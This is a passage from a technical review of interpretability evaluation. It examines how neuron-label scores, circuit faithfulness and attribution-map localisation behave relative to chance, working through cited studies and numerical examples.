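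### Tests with missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests to find out which scores can detect a label that is too narrow or too broad. Both start with a neuron whose correct concept is known and a list of the examples that show that concept.

1. For the missing-labels test, they delete each positive entry in the list with a probability of one half. The concept then covers about half as many examples, like "black cats" for a neuron that activates on all cats.
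2. For the extra-labels test, they keep every positive entry and mark random other examples as positive until the concept covers about twice as many.
3. They recompute the score and check whether it has dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. They repeat this for many neurons and report the share for which the score dropped.

A score passes if it drops for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues required this drop for real units from vision and language models and for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

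Suppose a neuron activates on exactly the 10 dog pictures in a set of 1,000. The missing-labels list has 5 of the dog pictures, and the extra-labels list has all 10 plus 10 pictures of other things.

| Score | Correct list | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
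| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| AUPRC | 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on examples with the concept minus its average on the rest.

The extra labels barely lower AUROC because it measures false alarms as a share of the 990 inactive pictures. Ten false alarms are only 1% of those pictures, and AUROC falls by half that share, or about 0.005. With one false alarm per active picture, the drop would be only about 0.0005 for a neuron that activates on one picture in 1,000, but 0.21 for one that activates on 300. AUROC's chance level doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing targets of different sizes, but the same property makes it insensitive to broad labels on rare neurons.

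Correcting recall for chance doesn't solve the problem. Subtracting the chance level gives 0.99 for the correct list and 0.98 for the one with extra labels. Dividing by it separates them clearly, at 100 and 50, but the list with missing labels also gets 100. For a given neuron, recall divided by chance always ranks labels in the same order as precision, so it also fails to penalize labels that are too narrow. Kappa would fall to 0.66 for both flawed lists in this example, but it isn't among the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues tested.

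Their results were:

| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1, IoU |
| Fail on missing labels | Precision, mean activation difference, inverse AUROC, inverse balanced accuracy |
| Fail on extra labels | Recall, AUROC, balanced accuracy, correlation and rank correlation with top-and-random sampling |
| Fail both | Accuracy, rank correlation |
| Inconclusive | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC |

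The "inverse" scores treat the concept's examples, rather than the neuron's, as the target. On real neurons, the five passing scores detected each change at least 93% of the time. Recall never detected extra labels, and AUROC detected them for 59% of neurons.

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most failures to rare activations. When simulated neurons activated on more than 10% of examples, every score except recall passed the extra-labels test. Real neurons often activate on far fewer examples, and training sparse autoencoders encourages their features to activate rarely.

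### Why the sampling matters

Judging every example in a large collection takes a lot of work, but a small random sample may contain no examples that activate a rare neuron. If a neuron activates on 0.2% of examples, a random sample of 50 will include one of them only about 10% of the time. Researchers therefore often use top-and-random sampling, which combines examples that strongly activate the neuron with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this method with 25 examples from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 drawn at random.

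Correlation detected extra labels for 99.9% of neurons with uniform sampling, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling. The example with 10 dogs shows why. All the strongly activating pictures show dogs, so the extra labels can appear only in the random half of the sample. The extra labels are on 1% of pictures, so there is a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) that 25 random pictures include none. When a sample includes none, the correct list and the one with extra labels get the same score.

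Oversampling the top examples makes correlation behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why labels for language model neurons had very high correlations under top-and-random sampling but relatively low F1 scores in a later study. Weighting each random example by the number of examples it represents would remove the bias on average. But 25 random examples would still usually miss a concept's rare false alarms, so neurons that activate less often need more random examples.

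Some tests generate new pictures from a label. The researchers know that these pictures show the concept, but usually don't know which other pictures in the collection also show it. Their list of pictures that show the concept is therefore incomplete, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that such tests can only use scores that favour narrow labels.

### Do the passing scores find the right label?

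Passing the tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They scored every pair of neuron and candidate label, then used AUPRC to measure how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. Chance AUPRC is close to zero because nearly all pairs are incorrect. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 labels, for example, it would be 0.001.

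Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, F1 and IoU at 0.81, AUROC at 0.77, and recall at 0.67. With top-and-random sampling, correlation fell to 0.66.

Precision scored 0.80, almost the same as F1, although it fails the missing-labels test. This is probably because most of the wrong labels in this experiment were for unrelated classes. Precision's bias toward narrow labels causes errors only if the candidates include a narrower version of the right label. The missing- and extra-labels tests have a similar limitation because they use random errors, and errors in real labels are rarely random. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories and got nearly identical results.

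Cosine similarity is also very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, a problem that neither test reveals. Correlation subtracts the average first, which leaves it as the safest of the 18.

### Circuit size as the highlighted share

The edges of a circuit are the connections between its components. In a language model, these components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and the larger blocks that process each word separately. To test a circuit, researchers keep its edges intact and replace the signals on all other edges, often with signals from a different prompt. If the circuit is good, the model still gives its usual answer.

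A circuit's size affects its score, much as the highlighted share of an attribution map affects the map's score. A circuit that contains every edge reproduces the model perfectly, just as a map that highlights everything covers the whole target. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which is designed to account for circuit size. One of its tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary".

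To compare different kinds of circuit, the benchmark measures their size as a weighted edge count. Including a component counts as including all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only some of the component's neurons, each edge counts in proportion:

circuit size = sum over the circuit's edges of (neurons included in the edge's source/all neurons in the source)

For example, a component with 100 outgoing edges and a quarter of its neurons in the circuit adds 25 to the count. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the network gives the circuit's share, k.

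The benchmark measures how well a circuit reproduces the model with a score called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing))/(m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and an alternative, and "nothing" means the model with every component replaced. The formula resembles the general correction for chance, but it gives zero to an empty circuit instead of a random one of the same size, so a separate random control is still necessary.

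Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness for circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, then join the points with straight lines. They summarise the curve in two ways:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher values are better, and they favour circuits that improve performance on the task.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower values are better, and they favour circuits that behave like the whole model, including its mistakes.

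For GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, random circuits had a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. A circuit with zero faithfulness at every size up to 50% would get exactly these scores, because the area under the straight line from 0 at half the edges to 1 at all of them is 0.25. The random circuits' CPR probably reflects the spacing of the sizes more than anything the circuits do.

Sizes are also on a linear scale, so small circuits have little influence on the result. Suppose one method reaches perfect faithfulness with 1% of the edges and another needs 10%, and each scores zero at all smaller sizes. Their CMDs would be about 0.01 and 0.07, which look similar next to a chance level of 0.75, although one circuit is ten times as large as the other.

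The table gives CMDs for three models on the same task. The last column gives the AUROC for a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Gemma-2 | CMD, Llama-3.1 | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
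| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | – | – | 0.28 |

Exact edge patching replaces the signal on each edge in turn and measures the effect. The two EAP-IG methods (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) estimate this effect from gradients, and node attribution patching does the same for components instead of edges. The information flow routes method selects components whose output resembles the next component's input. Its circuits did worse than random ones on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

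CPR has no fixed maximum, because a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports values as high as 5.6. Without a maximum, CPR can't be expressed as a share of the possible gain over chance, so it has to appear beside the random circuits' score.

### What AUROC hides when few edges are true

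When the true circuit is known, the benchmark ranks all edges by score and computes the AUROC, with the true edges as positives. The random ranking scored 0.44, within normal variation around the chance level of 0.5 for a small circuit. For example, with 20 true edges among 1,000, the AUROC of a single random ranking has a standard deviation of about 0.065.

AUROC does not show how many false edges a method keeps along with the true ones. Suppose a method sorts 1,000 edges into those it keeps and those it discards, and it keeps 80% of the true edges and 18% of the false ones. Its AUROC is 0.81, equal to the best result in the table.

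| True edges in the network | True edges kept | False edges kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 144 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 16 | 176 | 0.08 |

With 20 true edges, 11 of every 12 edges in the proposed circuit are wrong, which anyone planning to study each edge by hand would need to know. AUPRC and precision at the true circuit's size would both show this, and the chance level for each is the true edges' share of the network.

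Node attribution patching and exact edge patching scored about 0.3, well below chance, so they tended to rank true edges below false ones, possibly because of the sign of the scores. If edges are ranked from most positive to most negative, true edges that work against the right answer end up at the bottom, even when their effect is strong.

### Random circuits of the same size

Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size controls for size directly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 75 circuits from five Pythia language models. In the task, a sequence of five words appears twice, and the model has to predict the word that followed it the first time. The paper found the circuits with ACDC, a method that tests edges one by one and removes those that barely affect the model's output. It then compared each circuit with 100 random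 sets with the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets.

With 100 random sets, each circuit has a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. But the random sets may have been too easy to beat, because Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the edges independently, without requiring them to connect. Copying a word needs at least two attention heads in sequence: one that attends to the preceding word and another that finds the earlier match. A signal that passes from the input through both heads to the output uses three edges. A random set may well contain some route from input to output, but it is unlikely to contain the one that does the copying. In the largest model, the circuits kept about 2.8% of the edges, so a random set contains any particular three-edge route with a probability of about 0.028³, or 1 in 46,000. In the smallest model, where circuits kept 31%, the probability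 is about 1 in 34.

Even methods that use information about the edges can fail for this reason. When Bayat Makou and colleagues selected edges by their EAP-IG scores at the same circuit sizes, the selected edges kept only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in the larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. They point out that the top-scoring edges, when selected independently, may not form a working circuit. Beating random edges therefore shows that a circuit's edges work together, but the edges of other connected circuits of the same size might also work together.

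A stricter test would give every edge a random score and build a circuit from these scores with the same software used for the real circuit. Some methods start at the output and work backwards, adding only edges that lead to components already in the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues instead require every component between the input and the output to have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge. Either rule would produce connected random circuits.

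*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) compares each circuit with random subgraphs and with a same-size selection based on weight magnitude. The second baseline tests whether a method does more than pick out the network's largest weights. It can be harder to beat than random subgraphs.

Matching the number of edges also requires counting every edge that the test leaves intact. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. They therefore test a larger circuit than they report, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The weighted edge count in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark would include them.

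Size also affects comparisons between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the IoU of the edges in pairs of circuits found in the same model for similar words. It averaged 0.79 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest. Two random circuits that each keep a share q of the edges have an expected IoU of about q/(2 − q), which is 0.18 for the smallest model and 0.014 for the largest. The measured overlap is about 4 times the chance level in the smallest model and 27 times in the largest, but as a share of the possible gain over chance, it still falls from 0.75 to 0.38.

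### A circuit that only just beats chance

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) reports a much smaller lead over random circuits. The paper studies a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, as coming from top quarks or from lighter particles. The model has 16 attention heads in its main layers. Rai and Ganguly switched off each head in turn, kept the six whose removal mattered most, and switched off the other ten. The model's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.953.

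They describe this as recovering 97.3% of the full model's performance. But guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, which is 51% of the full model's 0.979. Measured from 0.5, the circuit recovers 95% of the performance. More importantly, 200 random sets of six heads had a mean AUROC of 0.869, which is 77% by the same measure.

Eight of the 200 random sets did at least as well as the circuit, which puts it at the 96th percentile, with a p-value of 9/201, or 0.045. There are 8,008 possible sets of six heads from 16, so if the sample is representative, about 320 sets match or beat the circuit.

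Random sets do well here partly because they keep 37.5% of the heads, a much larger share than in the Pythia circuits. The rest of the network also stays in place. A simple classifier that Rai and Ganguly trained on the particle data before it reached any of these heads had an AUROC of 0.918. The most important head alone recovers 88.6% of the model's full AUROC, or about 0.868, almost the same as the average for random sets of six. A random set includes that head 37.5% of the time. To test whether the other five heads were well chosen, one could compare the circuit only with random sets that contain the most important head.

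The result also shows a weakness of using a z-score for this comparison, one of the measures that Seth and colleagues report. The random sets have a standard deviation of 0.125, so the circuit is only 0.67 standard deviations above their mean. In a normal distribution, that would put it at about the 75th percentile, but it is actually at the 96th. The percentiles differ because a few random sets score very badly, which increases the standard deviation without producing more high scores. Rai and Ganguly therefore report the percentile instead of the z-score.

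### Choosing between circuits of equal size

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so the score has to identify the better of two good candidates as well as separate good circuits from random ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* using pairs of circuits of the same size. They computed faithfulness on one set of prompts, as how close each circuit's output probabilities were to the whole model's. On a separate set of 100 prompts, they measured behaviour, which for most tasks was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on behaviour.

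A coin flip would misrank half the pairs, or slightly fewer because ties count as correct. The table shows misranking rates for circuits that four automated methods found in pretrained language models. The columns show what replaced the signals outside the circuit: signals from other prompts (resampling), average signals or zeros. The number in brackets is the average loss in behaviour, in percentage points, when a pair was misranked.

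| Discovery method | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

EAP is the simpler forerunner of EAP-IG, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep by training.

With resampling, faithfulness scores identified the better circuit in a pair much more often than a coin flip would. Most of the mistakes led to only a small loss, and some may be noise. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one percentage point is a single prompt, so it isn't always clear which circuit is better. Resampling also has an advantage in this comparison because Geng and colleagues used it to measure behaviour. Part of the increase in the other columns may come from using different kinds of replacement for faithfulness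 and behaviour.

Some failures are too large for noise to explain. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues swapped some parts of published circuits for others, keeping the size fixed. On a task about comparing years, faithfulness with zeros misranked 53% of the pairs, slightly worse than a coin flip, with an average loss of 25.5 percentage points each time. Matching circuits for size prevents a larger one from scoring higher simply because it is larger, but the wrong circuit can still score higher.

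Geng and colleagues blame the replaced signals. A circuit normally receives input from the rest of the network, and it can score well because the replacements disrupt it less, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts, and in 60, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

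This shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. Testing whether the repair is specific to misranked pairs requires running the same search, with 50 attempts per pair, on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If the search could reverse most of those too, the 96 repairs would mainly show that the rankings are easy to change.

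## Does a score above chance show that the model uses the region?

An attribution method that highlights whatever object stands out in a photograph could score well above chance even if the model relies on the background. Akhtar points out that any method that favours the foreground gets a higher localisation score, whatever the model does.

A localisation benchmark involves a target, a map and a model, and comparing each pair requires a different test:

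| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the map point at the target? | Measure IoU, precision, mass inside the target or the pointing game |
| Does the model rely on the target? | Replace the target and measure how much the output changes |
| Does the model rely on what the map highlights? | Replace the highlighted region and measure how much the output changes |

Localisation scores answer only the question about the map and the target.

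### Overlap and reliance in heart ultrasound

Han and Kim ran all three tests on models that estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Doctors calculate it from the chamber's largest and smallest volumes. The study used ultrasound videos of 1,276 adults and 1,182 children. In each video, an expert had traced the ventricle in the two frames that show these volumes.

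The two models are R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, and VideoMAE, a transformer. Each receives 32 frames of a video. Han and Kim made attribution maps with Grad-CAM for R(2+1)D and with a method that combines attention and gradients for VideoMAE. Both methods give one value to each cell of a 7 by 7 grid. The overlap score is the precision of the top 30% of cells, and its measured chance level is 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children.

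To measure reliance, Han and Kim filled the ventricle's cells in every frame with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of cells that neither the expert nor the map had marked. They also replaced the highlighted cells outside the ventricle, in case the model relied on something that the expert had not traced.

| Model and patients | Precision divided by chance | Effect of replacing the ventricle, divided by the control's | Cases where neither region mattered | AUROC of overlap for reliance |
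|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, adults | 3.55 | 2.0 | 62% | 0.52 |
| R(2+1)D, adults | 4.20 | 6.0 | 13% | 0.67 |
| R(2+1)D, children | 4.71 | 3.4 | 17% | 0.70 |

For adults, the two models' overlap scores differ by 18%, but their reliance on the ventricle differs by a factor of three. The maps also highlighted the ventricle when the model didn't seem to rely on it. In the adult cases where neither region mattered, precision was still 3.39 times chance for VideoMAE and 2.42 times chance for R(2+1)D.

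The last column shows how well overlap identifies the videos in which the model relied on the ventricle. Han and Kim counted a model as relying on the ventricle when replacing it moved the prediction sufficiently more than the control did. For VideoMAE, the AUROC of 0.52 is close to chance (0.5), so a high overlap is almost no help in determining whether the model used the ventricle in that video. For R(2+1)D, overlap is somewhat informative.

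Incomplete tracings explain little of this. VideoMAE relied on highlighted cells outside the ventricle, but not on the ventricle itself, in only 3.3% of its cases, and R(2+1)D did so in only 4.8% of its adult cases.

In Han and Kim's results, R(2+1)D has a higher overlap score on children than on adults, but it relies less on the ventricle in children. This doesn't fit their conclusion that overlap ranks models correctly but understates the differences between them.

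### Replacing two frames or all of them

Han and Kim found that replacing the ventricle in all 32 frames had twice the effect of the control. When they replaced it only in the two frames that the expert had traced, the prediction moved by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the control, and neither region mattered in 95% of cases. Someone who ran only the two-frame test would have concluded that the model ignores the ventricle.

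The two results differ because the other 30 frames still show the ventricle, including moments when it is almost at its fullest or emptiest. Replacing two frames tests whether the model needs those particular frames, while replacing every frame tests whether it needs to see the ventricle at all.

Even the test on all frames can miss reliance on the ventricle. The muscle around it moves as the heart contracts, so a model could get similar information from the muscle. Han and Kim acknowledge that such a model would count as not using the ventricle under their test.

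### Testing the study's measurements

Han and Kim argue that researchers need to measure the chance level with random maps, because the target's share of the image doesn't account for the structure of attribution maps. But such structure, including the clumping discussed earlier, doesn't change average precision if every cell is equally likely to be highlighted. The measured chance levels of 0.164 and 0.124 correspond to about 8 and 6 of the 49 cells.

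The rule for drawing the target on the grid is a more likely reason for a gap between the chance level and the area share. A cell counts as ventricle if more than 20% of it lies inside the tracing, which enlarges the target. For example, a rectangle 1.5 cells wide and 3.5 cells high has an area of 5.25 cells, or 10.7% of the grid. If one of its corners sits on a cell corner, it covers at least a quarter of each of 8 cells, so the target becomes 8/49, or 16.3%. Using the area share as the chance level would make a map look about 50% better relative to chance. Han and Kim do not report the ventricle's area share, so the size of the gap in their data is unknown.

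All three reported ratios are also higher than the stated threshold allows. Precision divided by chance equals recall divided by the share of cells highlighted. Recall is at most 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, when a map highlights 30% of the cells. Either the maps highlighted fewer cells than the description implies, or Han and Kim calculated the ratios in some other way.

VideoMAE's raw scores suggest a ratio lower than 3.55. Han and Kim trained the model three times from different random seeds, and its average precision was 0.46, 0.52 and 0.51. The mean is about 3.0 times the chance level of 0.164. If the ratio for R(2+1)D is correct, its overlap score is about 40% higher than VideoMAE's, rather than 18% higher.

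A precision of 0.50 on 15 highlighted cells means that 7 or 8 of them fall inside the target, which has only about 8 cells on average. If VideoMAE's maps did highlight 15 cells, they covered almost the whole ventricle in most videos, and precision varied mainly with the ventricle's size. This would help explain why overlap failed to identify the videos in which the model relied on the ventricle.

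The reliance ratios are also hard to interpret. The control cells can include the black corners outside the fan-shaped ultrasound image, and filling a black corner with pixels from the heart is an unusual change. VideoMAE's ratio of 2 could mean that the model relies less on the ventricle than R(2+1)D does, or that it reacts more strongly to changes elsewhere.

VideoMAE was also a weak model, with an average error of 6.8 percentage points against 4.7 for R(2+1)D. *The segmentation ceiling* (Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 4.1 on the same collection of adult videos, using a network that combines convolution and attention. VideoMAE may therefore have relied little on the ventricle because it learned the task poorly, and the result might not apply to transformers in general.

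Random noise is a less likely explanation for the results. Han and Kim repeated the replacements in two independent batches, with new random pixels and control cells each time, and estimated a reliability of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But high reliability shows only that the measurement is repeatable, and results from a badly chosen control would be repeatable too.

### The choice of replacement

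Han and Kim replace the ventricle with pixels that keep the mix of brightness found around it but destroy its shape, so they interpret the effect as reliance on the ventricle's structure. But the ventricle is dark in ultrasound and the pixels come from outside it, so the replacement probably also brightens it, and a different replacement might give a different answer.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much this choice can matter. They removed patches from breast MRI scans, starting with those an attribution map ranked most important, and tracked a transformer classifier's confidence. The table gives the area under the confidence curve. Lower values are better because they mean confidence fell sooner.

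| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Attention masking removes a patch by making the transformer ignore it. With this method, HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, does clearly better than a random order, but with black patches it does slightly worse. The black and white values were far outside the range of the real scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think these unnatural inputs disrupted the model whichever patches they removed. Ablation scores therefore need a random control as much as localisation scores do.

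A change in training can also improve localisation without clearly improving how well the maps describe the model. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in MRI scans. One version had an extra training objective that encouraged its Grad-CAM maps to move with the image when the image was flipped or cropped.

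| Test | Ordinary training | Extra objective | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27% | 36% | Higher |
| Mass inside the tumour | 11% | 18% | Higher |
| Restoring highlighted pixels first | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Removing highlighted pixels first | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Removing highlighted regions first | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Both localisation scores went up, but of the three ablation tests, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The ablation tests measure whether the model relies on what the map highlights, so they don't show whether it relies on the tumour.

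For pituitary tumours, both networks were over 94% accurate, but their maps peaked inside the tumour in less than 13% of scans. The maps may still correctly show what the networks used. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other information, such as which slice of the brain someone selected. If a network had learned this shortcut, an accurate map would have a low localisation score.

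### When the relevant region is known

The case for localisation scores is much stronger when researchers design the task so that the model has to use the target. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, did this with about 45,000 brain MRI scans. Measurements of single structures, such as the volume of the hippocampus, are related to measurements across the whole brain, partly because larger heads have larger structures. A model could therefore predict them without looking at the structure itself. To prevent this, the researchers predicted each target measurement from other brain measurements and kept only the part that those could not explain.

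They then trained new models on scans with the structure blanked out. The table compares the models' R², the share of variation they predict, with and without the structure. "Found" means the structure was among the map's three highest-ranked regions. "False alarm" means the map gave high importance to something more than 2 cm from the structure.

| Target | R²: full scan | R²: blanked out | Grad-CAM: found | SmoothGrad: found | LRP: false alarm | SmoothGrad: false alarm |
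|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.74 | 0.00 | 71% | 99% | 45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0% | 99% | 40% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 0.88 | 0.03 | 84% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.72 | 0.04 | 6% | 99% | 72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0% | 99% | 99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.51 | 0.00 | 14% | 100% | 86% | 22% |
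| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.46 | 0.00 | 68% | 99% | 35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.41 | 0.00 | 61% | 99% | 15% | 2% |

Blanking out the structure removed nearly all predictive power, so a model that predicts the measurement well must use that area. The main exception was the brain stem, which is not in the table, where R² fell only from 0.77 to 0.31. The blanked area extends 20 mm beyond the structure in one description of the test and 2 mm in another. If the wider margin is correct, the test shows only that the useful information lies within 20 mm of the structure.

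The maps ranked 101 regions, so a random ranking would put the right one in the top three about 3% of the time. Grad-CAM never found the putamen or the short insular gyrus. The models had to use these regions, so the low score shows that Grad-CAM failed, not that the models used an unexpected strategy.

LRP's false alarms are weaker evidence of failure. A model can better estimate the corrected volume of the hippocampus by comparing the hippocampus with the rest of the brain. The rest of the brain can't predict the corrected volume alone, but it can help when the hippocampus is visible, so LRP may be right to highlight some distant regions. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that medical explanations should prioritise regions directly related to the target. That preference is reasonable for medical use, but it doesn't show that LRP misdescribed the model.

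The ranking of the methods reversed on ImageNet photographs, where Grad-CAM and LRP had more of their mass inside the object outlines than SmoothGrad. Siegel and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM and LRP are suited to photographs and fail on brain scans. But they did not check how much the photograph classifier relied on the outlined object, so Grad-CAM and LRP may just highlight prominent objects, whether or not the classifier uses them.

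### What a score at chance shows

Han and Kim point out that overlap can still be informative, since a map highlighting the edge of the ultrasound image would score at chance. In their results over time, for example, VideoMAE's maps gave the two traced frames 0.985 times the importance that an even spread over the video would have given them. This agrees with the ablation test, in which replacing the ventricle in those frames had no more effect than the control.

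A chance-level score can also mean that the map misses what the model uses. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays. For one of them, MedGemma, attention overlapped less with the radiologists' boxes (0.037) than with shifted or randomly placed boxes (0.042 to 0.052). The researchers then covered small patches of each X-ray one at a time to see which ones affected the answer. About 15% of the total effect came from inside the radiologists' boxes, while 9% of the attention fell there. The model therefore relied on the boxed areas more than its attention suggested.

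To check their method, Sadanandan and Behzadan showed that maps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers beat shuffled maps on a second dataset. But some of MedGemma's maps did too. Gradient-weighted attention maps from a fine-tuned MedGemma beat the shuffled maps by 17.1 percentage points in the pointing game, more than the 12.5 points for one of the classifiers. On the first dataset, the same kind of map correlated negatively with the effects of covering patches, so beating chance on one dataset did not mean that the method tracked what the model used on another.

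A low score can also arise because the model barely uses the image. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had an overlap of only 0.012 with the radiologists' boxes. Its answer was the same 99.1% of the time without the X-ray, and only 0.5% of the total effect of covering patches came from inside the boxes. MedGemma's overlap score is also low, but only the ablation tests show that the reason is different.

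## How should a benchmark report its results against chance?

A benchmark that has measured a chance level can compare a score with it in three ways. The difference subtracts the chance level from the score, and the ratio divides the score by the chance level. The rescaled score is the corrected score introduced with kappa, which for a maximum of 1 is (observed − chance)/(1 − chance). For the two cuts of the example map:

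| | Cut A | Cut B |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance IoU | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Rescaled score | 0.39 | 0.33 |

All three rank Cut A higher, as they must when two results have the same score but different chance levels. When the scores also differ, their rankings can differ.

### Why the ratio favours small targets

Precision cannot exceed 1 and its chance level is p, so the ratio, like lift, cannot exceed 1/p. In the next table, Cut A's true and false positive rates stay fixed and only the size of the target changes.

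| Target cells | Precision | Difference | Ratio | Highest possible ratio | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.77 |
| 60 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 3.9 | 20 | 0.15 |

When the target shrinks from 30 cells to 5, the ratio rises from 2.2 to 3.9, while raw precision and the rescaled score both fall by more than half. Dividing the ratio by its ceiling doesn't help, because that just gives the raw precision. The rescaled score is very sensitive when the target is large. On the 90-cell target, its divisor is only 0.10, so a change of 0.01 in precision changes the score by 0.10, and a map that misses the target completely scores −9.

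The ratio may have misled readers of Han and Kim's heart-ultrasound study, because it makes the convolutional model look better grounded on children than on adults. Multiplying each ratio by its chance level gives the precision it implies:

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.164 | 0.124 |
| Ratio | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Highest possible ratio | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Implied precision | 0.69 | 0.58 |
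| Difference | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Rescaled score | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Adults score higher on every measure except the ratio, and in the ablation test the model also relied more on the ventricle in adults. The apparent conflict between overlap and reliance in these two groups may therefore come from using the ratio rather than from the maps. However, the implied precisions are uncertain because the reported ratios are higher than the study's stated threshold allows.

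Ratios also depend on the order of averaging. Suppose two methods each run on one image with a large target (p = 0.50) and one with a small target (p = 0.05):

| | Precision, large target | Precision, small target | Mean difference | Mean ratio | Mean rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 0.43 |
| Method Y | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 0.18 |

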